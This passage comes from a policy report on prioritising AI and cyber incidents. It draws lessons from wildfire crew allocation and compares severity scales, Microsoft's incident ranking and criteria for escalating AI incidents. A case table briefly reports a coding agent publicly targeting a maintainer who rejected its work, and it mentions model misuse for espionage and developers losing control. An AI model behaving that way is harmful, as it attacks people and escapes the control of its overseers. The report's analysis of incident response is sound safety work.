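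If the national centre can't fill a request, it must normally say so within 48 hours. The local commander can then change plans or seek help elsewhere. Such notice would have helped many callers in October 2026, but 48 hours is far too long to wait during a fast AI-enabled attack.

During the 2026 season, NMAC also narrowed the work it wanted crews to do. In *Limiting Suppression Repair Work* (2026), it told regions to do only the most critical repairs to land damaged by firefighting. In *Management of Suppression Resources at National Preparedness Level 5* (2026), it asked busy regions to consider forming groups of crews that would move from fire to fire and do one short, important task at each. An AI response firm could similarly send its best engineers to spend an hour isolating a system and leave the clean-up to the operator.

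### Whether managers follow their own rankings

California's two regional centres rank fires with a published points table. Each fire can score up to 5 points on each of 12 criteria. For example, an evacuation in progress earns 5 points, while one that is possible within two or three days earns 1 or 2. Managers may depart from the resulting order.

For *A historical analysis of factors driving the daily prioritization of wildland fires*, Nguyen, Belval and colleagues wrote a program that scored fires using official daily reports for 2016 to 2020, then compared its ranking with the fire managers' ranking. On days with more than one fire, the program ranked 74 percent of fires within one and a half places of their actual rank. Some of the larger gaps came from errors in the program. For example, it searched for keywords and so missed a warning that a fire threatened numerous sites on the ancestral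 lands of the Karuk tribe. In a separate statistical model, threatened or damaged buildings, fire size and evacuations had the most influence on rank.

Managers therefore seem to follow their rules fairly closely, but the rules may still be poor. California gives a fire more points if crews expect to contain it soon, but only up to 5 of the 60. Suppose one fire scores 50 on the other criteria and would take 18 days to contain, while another scores 45 and would take two days. Adding the points for containment time brings the totals to 52 and 50, so the slower fire comes first. If the other points measured harm per day, the cμ rule would put the quicker fire far ahead, because crews could contain it in a ninth of the time. Nguyen and colleagues similarly criticize most regions' criteria for measuring the danger a fire poses rather than how much crews could reduce it. A few regions consider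 the chance of success, and Californian managers may do so informally.

A fire ranked as a high priority also does not necessarily get more crews. Nguyen and colleagues knew of no research on the link between rank and crews assigned, but they cite earlier work suggesting that fires with more media attention and political pressure may get more help regardless of rank.

Figures from a single day in 2026 suggest that a fire's rank affects how many people it gets, but that other things do too. In the *Incident Management Situation Report* (2026) for 3 August, three fires on the edge of Spokane, Washington, were at the top of the Northwest's list. They had gained 434 people since the previous report, for a total of 920. Further down, an Oregon fire that was already 90 percent contained had lost only 19 people and still had 694. Another fire, ranked 23rd, had gained 259. The order is only approximate,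 because the list groups fires by the team that manages them. Some crews may also have had to stay to stop a contained fire from escaping. A new 96-acre fire a mile from the town of Grants Pass already had 450 people, which fits the rule that new fires come first.

By then the three fires near Spokane had destroyed 660 structures. Crews arriving later could still protect other homes, but points for damage already done would not have helped managers see the danger earlier.

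### What happens to fires left short

NMAC wrote on 14 August, in *Availability of Interagency CIMTs at PL 5* (2026), that it had too few incident management resources to provide everything requested for every fire. At times only one of the teams that run complex fires was free, and occasionally none were. Every request for such a team had been filled, but some teams had arrived late and others had stayed longer than planned.

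Other kinds of help did run out. The group's *NMAC Notes* (2026) for 17 August list 187 unfilled requests, none for a crew and 145 for supervisors and specialists. National Forest Advocates, a campaign group, says the Guardian saw internal data showing more than 600 unfilled requests over 72 hours in the middle of the month. Such totals can count one need several times, because a commander who asks again gets a new request number. An AI firm may also be short of people who can lead a response, in which case hiring more analysts will not help much.

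It is much harder to say what the shortages cost. The table compares six fires in the Northwest on 3 and 17 August.

| Fire | People assigned on 3 August | Acres on 3 August | Acres on 17 August | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0 | 950 | 5,000 | 5.3 times |
| Border 2 | 0 | 5,024 | 14,600 | 2.9 times |
| Paradise | 332 | 1,203 | 5,330 | 4.4 times |
| Little Giant | 1,389 | 38,530 | 132,990 | 3.5 times |
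| Grasshopper | 1,244 | 30,729 | 90,600 | 2.9 times |
| Kaiser Canyon | 968 | 136,422 | 138,200 | 1.01 times |

Luna, a fire in North Cascades National Park, had grown fastest and still had no crew on 17 August. Little Giant more than tripled in size with 1,389 people on it. Managers send most people to the fires that are hardest to stop, so simply comparing growth on fires with and without crews can make crews look ineffective. Managers may also leave a remote fire alone because the ground is too dangerous or because the fire threatens little, and the notes include no reason for leaving Luna without a crew. A fairer test would compare fires that narrowly got crews with fires that narrowly missed out, since those would be much alike in other ways. Response firms could run the same test if they recorded what happened to the callers they narrowly refused.

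Some reports suggest that delay can do harm. *Federal Job Cuts Are Making Wildfires Harder to Fight* (Dance, 2026) describes a team in central Utah that asked for help and waited days for it. By the time help came, the fire had spread significantly and two firefighters had died in a helicopter crash. It is unknown whether earlier help would have prevented the crash. Nguyen and colleagues cite research which found that fires are more likely to be contained when they have more crews and equipment for their size.

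Policy also affects the shortage. On 11 August, the 25th consecutive day at level 5, NMAC confirmed in *National Preparedness Level 5, Day 25* (2026) that "full suppression remains our strategy". Critics told The Colorado Sun (2026) that this approach demands vast resources and prevents managers from letting carefully chosen fires burn for the good of the forest. AI responders gain nothing from letting an incident continue, but they could also decide in advance which ones to leave alone. For example, a chatbot that gives rude answers can probably wait until the surge is over.

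### What carries over to AI incidents

One repair may end several AI incidents, whereas crash victims each need their own treatment, so responders should rank possible actions as well as incidents. Wildfire managers do something similar when they put one team in charge of neighbouring fires. On 1 September, one team was managing the Three Queens fire and four others, according to that day's *NMAC Notes* (2026).

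Unlike a fire or an injury, an AI system has a developer who might be able to switch it off. Before ranking incidents, AI responders should therefore ask developers and operators which systems they can safely stop themselves. This would work like the first step of START, in which people who can walk move out of the way. That step was the most reliable one at the train crash, where 55 of the 58 people with green tags had only minor injuries. The other three are a reason to check again later, because an operator may believe it has isolated an agent that still has access somewhere else.

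Another difference from wildfire is that an attacker can learn the triage rules and exploit them. If a response agency announces that threats to hospitals come first, an attacker can stage a small intrusion at a hospital to draw responders away from a bank. The agency can make this harder by confirming that patients are in danger before it commits a whole team, and by keeping the details of its checks secret.

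Despite these differences, the case for setting rules beforehand is just as strong. The doctors at Memorial had to invent theirs in a flooded building without power, and they chose a bad proxy that a calm review would probably have caught. Fixed rules have their own danger, as the SOFA plans show, because an error in a formula affects the same group every time, while a tired doctor's errors vary from patient to patient. An agency should therefore test its rules on past incidents before adopting them and check whom they rank last.

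It also seems wise for someone other than the responding team to set the order. A crew at one fire can't see the others and will want to keep its helicopters, and NMAC gives its regional advisers no vote. The German law that the Constitutional Court struck down in 2025 had required two doctors to agree, for similar reasons. Nobody appears to have measured how much difference this separation of roles makes. It would be harder to arrange among competing response firms than in wildfire. NMAC has authority from the agencies that own the crews, but no comparable body can move one firm's engineers to another firm's client.

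Priorities need regular review. In a New York disaster drill, ambulance crews sorted 78 percent of the actors playing patients correctly, but of those whose condition changed during the exercise, 62 percent were re-sorted correctly. At national wildfire preparedness levels 4 and 5, the National Multi-Agency Coordinating Group (NMAC) meets every weekday. On 17 August it ranked the Northwest first and the Great Basin second, and by 1 September it had reversed the order. A daily meeting would be too slow for most AI attacks. Responders could instead agree on events that trigger a new ranking, such as a threat to life, a sign that an agent has spread or a report that an operator has regained control.

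Publishing the order and the reasons for it lets other people find mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues could test California's managers only because the state had published its points table and a public archive held the daily rankings. NMAC's notes are less useful because they give the order of the regions but rarely explain it. The notes for 1 September give several reasons for a recommendation to drop to level 4, but none for the group's decision to stay at level 5. Response firms published neither their criteria nor their rankings in October 2026, so outsiders could not make even this kind of check.

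## Rules for ranking cyber and AI incidents, and how they have performed

In October 2026, response firms did not publish their criteria, but governments and software companies have published several methods for rating incidents. Most are scales that label each incident, for example as "severe", regardless of what else is happening. If two severe incidents occur on the same night, responders who have only a scale don't know which to attend first. They also need a rule for choosing between incidents, and far fewer of those exist.

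### Severity scales for cyber incidents

The United States rates cyber incidents on a six-level scale that accompanies Presidential Policy Directive 41, issued in 2016.

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale critical services, the stability of the national government or American lives |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to do significant harm to public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties |
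| 3 | High | Likely to do demonstrable harm to the same interests |
| 2 | Medium | May harm them |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to harm them |
| 0 | Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |

CISA uses these levels to ration its technical help. According to its *Cyber Incident Resource Guide for Governors* (2023), the agency uses the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS) to score incidents that states report, then decides what support to offer based on the score and its available resources.

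*Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes the score as a weighted average between 0 and 100. The eight categories are the disruption to the victim's services, what the attacker has done, where in the network this happened, who the attacker is, what information the victim has lost, how hard recovery will be, how much other sectors depend on the victim, and the potential impact. If category i has weight wᵢ and score sᵢ, then

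score = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ.

An average can hide an extreme danger. If all eight categories had equal weight, an incident that scored 100 for potential impact and 20 for everything else would average 30 and rank below one that scored 40 throughout. CISA may avoid this by giving some categories much more weight, but outsiders can't check. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a public calculator for the system, uses made-up settings that differ from the agency's own.

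The categories also leave out how long a team would need to contain the incident. An incident scores higher if recovery is difficult, whereas the cμ rule gives it lower priority if it takes longer to contain. Recovery and containment are different jobs, but an incident that is hard to recover from may well be slow to contain too. If CISA followed the scores strictly, a team could spend a week on one victim while five quick cases waited.

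Speed is less of a problem, because under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* a federal agency should receive a rating within an hour of reporting an incident. But the security company LIFARS (2018) pointed out that the system does not account for several simultaneous compromises and leaves them to human judgement. Analysts may combine linked incidents into one, which helps them see the full scale of a campaign, but a combined score for an attack on 200 organisations does not show which one to help first.

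The incident categories used by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also set out who responds. In a category 1 emergency, ministers provide strategic leadership, while the NCSC coordinates the technical work across government and advises the victim. The categories don't cover how the NCSC should divide its staff between two emergencies at once.

### Which flaws to fix first

CISA has a more definite rule for software flaws, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree instead of a score. An organisation asks whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how badly it would affect the organisation's essential work and the public. The answers lead to one of four outcomes. The organisation fixes "Track" and "Track*" flaws at its usual pace but watches "Track*"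 flaws more closely. CISA recommends fixing "Attend" flaws faster than usual and "Act" flaws as soon as possible, with senior leaders involved.

The decision tree's designer must choose an outcome for every combination of answers, so averaging can't hide a dangerous combination. Staff can also trace why a flaw got its priority.

On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires civilian federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA acted partly because AI has increased how many flaws people find and shortened the time available to fix them. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services, lists the directive's four criteria: whether the system is exposed to the public internet,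 whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and the technical impact.

According to CyberScoop, if a flaw meets all four, an agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether attackers have already got in. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck notes that agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines. The directive does not bind contractors directly, but agencies must review their contracts with those who run federal systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

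The directive lets agencies leave some flaws until later, so it is a rule for choosing and not just a scale. But it doesn't help an agency choose when more flaws meet every criterion than the agency can fix in time. If ten such flaws appear at once and an agency's only team needs a day to fix each, the team can fix three before the deadline, but the criteria don't determine which three. The criteria also omit SSVC's question about the effect on the public, so a flaw in a payroll website could have the same deadline as one in a system that supports air traffic control.

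### Microsoft's ranking of security incidents

Some organisations have software that ranks incidents. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes a system that does this for tens of thousands of customers of Microsoft Defender, a security product. The paper cites earlier work in which large organisations had up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51 percent of them. It uses "triage" to mean deciding whether an incident is real, and treats putting incidents in order as a separate task called "prioritisation".

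The system breaks each incident into components, such as the type of alert, the attack technique and whether a critical machine is involved. Each component adds to the incident's score according to how rare it is and how often it appears. If n of the past month's N incidents contained a component, its rarity is

log((N + 1)/(n + 1)).

A component found in one of every 1,000 incidents therefore counts about three times as much as one found in one of every ten. Each additional copy of a component adds less than the one before, so in an incident of average length, ten copies add only 2.5 times as much as one. This prevents a noisy detector from pushing an incident to the top just by repeating itself.

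A rare signal may still be harmless, for example if it comes from a rule that one customer wrote. Microsoft's security researchers therefore multiply each component's rarity by a number between 0.1 and 2, mostly to reduce the weight of signals they know to be unimportant.

To test the system, expert researchers reviewed the full queues of 1,000 organisations and picked the incidents that deserved attention first, without knowing how any method had ranked those incidents. The table gives the share of each method's top ten that was also in the experts' top ten.

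| Method | Match with the experts' top ten |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's full system | 92.8% |
| Rarity and repetition only | 78.6% |
| Highest severity label | 52.1% |
| Number of alerts | 46.7% |
| Time | 13.7% |
| Random order | 9.5% |

Sorting by severity label missed nearly half of the experts' choices because, according to Freitas and colleagues, the labels are coarse and different products apply them inconsistently. Adding only the researchers' adjustments to the basic method raised agreement with the experts from 78.6 to 90.3 percent, so most of the improvement came from people's knowledge of which signals matter.

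The test measured agreement with experts, but nobody checked which incidents turned out to be damaging, so it does not show whether the ranking prevents harm. The test also ignored the order within the top ten, which matters to a team that can handle only one incident. It covered only queues with at least 50 incidents, which would exclude a rural water utility with few alerts. No ranking can help with an attack that the security software fails to detect.

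Evidence from real use is weaker. Analysts were 5.8 percent more likely to open the details of an incident in the system's top ten than of one that would have been in the top ten if ranked by severity. But they could see the system's ranking, and people tend to open what is at the top of a list. Of 17 customers who answered a survey, ten said the scores reflected priority, six said they partly did, and one said they did not.

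Microsoft ranks incidents only within each customer's own queue. A response firm could in principle use the same scores to compare callers, because an incident's score does not depend on what else is in the queue. Nobody has tested this. The score also leaves out how many people depend on the organisation, so a hospital and a clothes shop with identical alerts could get identical scores.

### Criteria for escalating AI incidents

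In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for deciding when to call for an international response to an AI incident. They narrowed these down from 27 possible considerations taken from AI law and from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did an AI system help to cause the incident? |
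| 2. Scope | Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)? |
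| 6. Spread across borders | Does containment need international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversible harm across borders | Would permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

Assessors escalate any incident that meets the third criterion, even if no harm has happened yet. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a summary of the framework, explains that they do so because there is little time to act and no single organisation can see the whole path from the event to the harm. Assessors also escalate severe incidents that need containment across borders. They issue alerts for informative near misses and for lesser incidents that matter to other countries, and they discard the rest.

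Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten documented cases.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
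| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI-generated news | Escalate |
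| A pro-Russian network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as the espionage campaign. Three cases were discarded for reasons other than low severity. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in the ricin plot, a legal exclusion covered the military case, and in the school shooting AI might have helped to detect the danger but did not cause it. "Discard" therefore means only that a case does not need this kind of response, and responders should not treat it as a low priority.

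The test cannot give an error rate because there was no independent list of right answers. Gomez and colleagues chose the cases and applied their own criteria, and they accept that other assessors might have judged differently. They escalated the Grok images and the psychological harm after grouping many small events together, but neither case met the severity scale's numerical definition of level 4 in any category of harm. Each scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no method for adding those scores up, so assessors apparently had to rely on their own sense that the total was severe.

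### Why escalation rules miss harms

Gomez and colleagues found that most existing laws apply only once someone has confirmed harm, a weakness that would also affect triage. Under California's SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights does not count as a critical safety incident until it leads to harm such as an injury. The developer can see the theft, but probably not what the thieves do afterwards. Public health rules are more cautious, requiring countries to report even one case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

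Laws also tend to assess incidents one at a time. At the peak, Grok users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while the whole pattern would score 4 or 5. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) deals with this by requiring financial firms to combine incidents that have the same root cause.

Thresholds can be too vague or too high. One of the tests in the EU AI Act is whether a model has breached "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which its developer cannot easily measure. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is measurable but high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. DORA's thresholds are measurable and lower. They include effects on more than 100,000 clients or 10 percent of users, disruption for over 24 hours, and losses above €100,000.

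Harms with no clear beginning or end are the hardest to fit into these rules. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show signs of a serious mental-health risk. Always escalating such a harm would keep responders on constant alert, while never escalating it would leave it without a response. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously and report abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses.

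A rule based on relative increases would catch a sudden deterioration, but it could make a steady harm seem acceptable. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users and 7,000 of them are at risk every week. A rule triggered by a 10 percent increase would take effect at 7,700, but never if the number stayed at 7,000. Developers would therefore need an absolute limit as well, and somebody else should probably set it, because developers see most of the early signs of harm and have the least incentive to report them.

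Severity scales also rarely consider who is affected. A chatbot that reinforces delusions is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis than to most other users. Gomez and colleagues suggest raising an incident's severity when its victims are especially vulnerable. Responders in the invented case would have reason to raise the severity of the chatbot incident because of its user.

### When nearly every incident gets the same rating

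A severity scale does little to rank incidents if most of them get the same rating. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, examined 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles in the AI Incident Database, from July 2014 to February 2025. On the severity ratings they used, 33 incidents were "negligible", 39 "minor", three "substantial" and none "severe", so 96 percent were in the bottom two levels. Two incidents picked at random would have the same rating about 46 percent of the time.

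The ratings came from a field about effects on national security, so they were a poor guide to physical harm. Abraham and colleagues point out that fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018 did not count as severe. The three incidents rated substantial included neither crash, but they did include a case about whether Tesla had misrepresented its driving software. Responders who relied on this field could have put a complaint about marketing ahead of a fatal crash.

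Abraham and colleagues propose classifying types of incident instead, by whether each is rare, expanding rapidly, or persistent, and whether anything is keeping it under control. Governments could then send investigators to the growing problems and only monitor the rare ones. This is a way to prioritize kinds of harm over months, but it doesn't tell responders which victims to help first when they have only hours to decide.

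Even for that purpose, news reports are a weak basis. Abraham and colleagues classified each month twice, once from the database and once from the collision reports that California requires. The two results agreed in 15.3 percent of months, against 9.7 percent expected by chance. They conclude that experts who know how companies are using the technology have to interpret the numbers. The mandatory reports were much fuller, with up to 22 collisions a month compared with at most four incidents in the database.

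### What AI developers must report

Several laws now require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) compares the rules in the EU, California and New York. The EU's reporting deadlines for these models are in a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

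| Rule | What developers report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | The same | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | The same | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The same | 15 days |
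| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours |

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Article 73 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities.

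Responders should not use these deadlines as an order of priority. The EU code gives a company two days to report a disrupted power grid but ten to report a death, while California's shortest deadline is for danger to life. The deadlines are also too long for most triage, since some attackers in 2026 broke in within three hours.

Reports can still help a government notice that several companies have the same problem, and under the EU code a company does not admit wrongdoing by filing one. But if one faulty model causes harm in Paris, Los Angeles and New York, its developer may have to report to three governments, and each may receive only part of the information. None of the three laws puts anyone in charge of dividing responders among those cities.

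China has a more complete framework for emergencies. Zhang and colleagues describe official guidelines from September 2025 that sort security incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines also cover prevention, early warning, response and recovery. The severity levels are again used to rate one incident at a time.

### Applying the rules to several incidents at once

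In the invented case, the hospital and chatbot incidents could both reach level 5 on the US severity scale, since each involves an imminent threat to life. They would then rank equally, even though one threatens five lives and the other threatens one. If no hacker were involved, the scale might not apply.

The payment agent's thefts, with 500,000 victims, are far above DORA's threshold of 100,000 clients, and the losses would probably pass its financial threshold too. DORA does not cover the hospital or the chatbot company because they are not financial firms. A team that looked only for incidents above a legal threshold might therefore start with the thefts, which most of the philosophical arguments put last.

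Assessors using the eight criteria for international escalation might discard all three incidents if each stayed within one country. Microsoft's system would rank each incident only against others at the same operator, so all three could be first in their own queues. CISA's score allows comparison between victims, but the agency uses it to allocate its own help and cannot direct a private firm's staff.

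The simulation by Cebrian and colleagues included a rule for choosing which AI reports a supervisor should process, but it did not cover sending teams to victims.

### Emergency plans for AI incidents

Most plans for AI emergencies focus on who should raise the alarm and when, rather than on whom to help first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels. At level 0 there are no signs of trouble, at level 1 signs appear only in research, and at level 2 there are isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point the same way. A government could use the levels to decide how worried to be, but a team shared by two countries at the same level could not use them to decide which to help first.

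Somani and colleagues recommend in the summary of their RAND report that developers write clear escalation protocols, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also want better coordination between government departments and between countries. The recommendations do not include a ranking of victims, a body to decide on one or a reserve of responders. Participants in the exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* similarly asked for escalation thresholds agreed in advance and for institutions to coordinate governments' response.

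In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) comes closer to proposing a body that could set priorities. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it did no harm. The developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could coordinate containment by companies and other parts of government.

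This definition could produce many reports, since one new way to bypass safeguards might weaken the cases for several models on the same day. Ortega leaves open how the agency should choose which incidents to investigate after containment, and does not discuss which to contain first. Ortega's example involves a single phishing attack on the electricity grid, and the proposal gives the agency no reserve teams.

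The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports on a meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries at the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025. Under the heading "Response capacity exists on paper only", it says that many organisations have never tested their plans, and that staff may have forgotten their training or learned procedures that are now out of date. It recommends emergency powers with explicit thresholds for their use, defined leadership and access to the necessary resources. Those powers could support a body like the one that ranks American wildfires, but the report does not say how leaders should choose between emergencies, and it does not propose a standing reserve.

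The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created a Cybersecurity Reserve of response services from trusted private firms. If several requests for help arrive at once, the criteria for ranking them include the scale and severity of each incident, the type of organisation affected, the risk of spread to other countries and what the requester has done to help itself. The Act does not weight these criteria, so officials still have to decide, for instance, whether a severe attack on one hospital comes before a milder one that could spread to ten hospitals.

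Victims cannot call on the reserve directly, because national authorities and other public bodies make the requests. The reserve is meant for major cyber incidents, so it would probably not help a hospital whose dosing agent had malfunctioned without an attack. A similar reserve for AI incidents would need engineers from the developers, since an outside security firm can disconnect one hospital's agent but cannot withdraw the faulty model from every other hospital using it.
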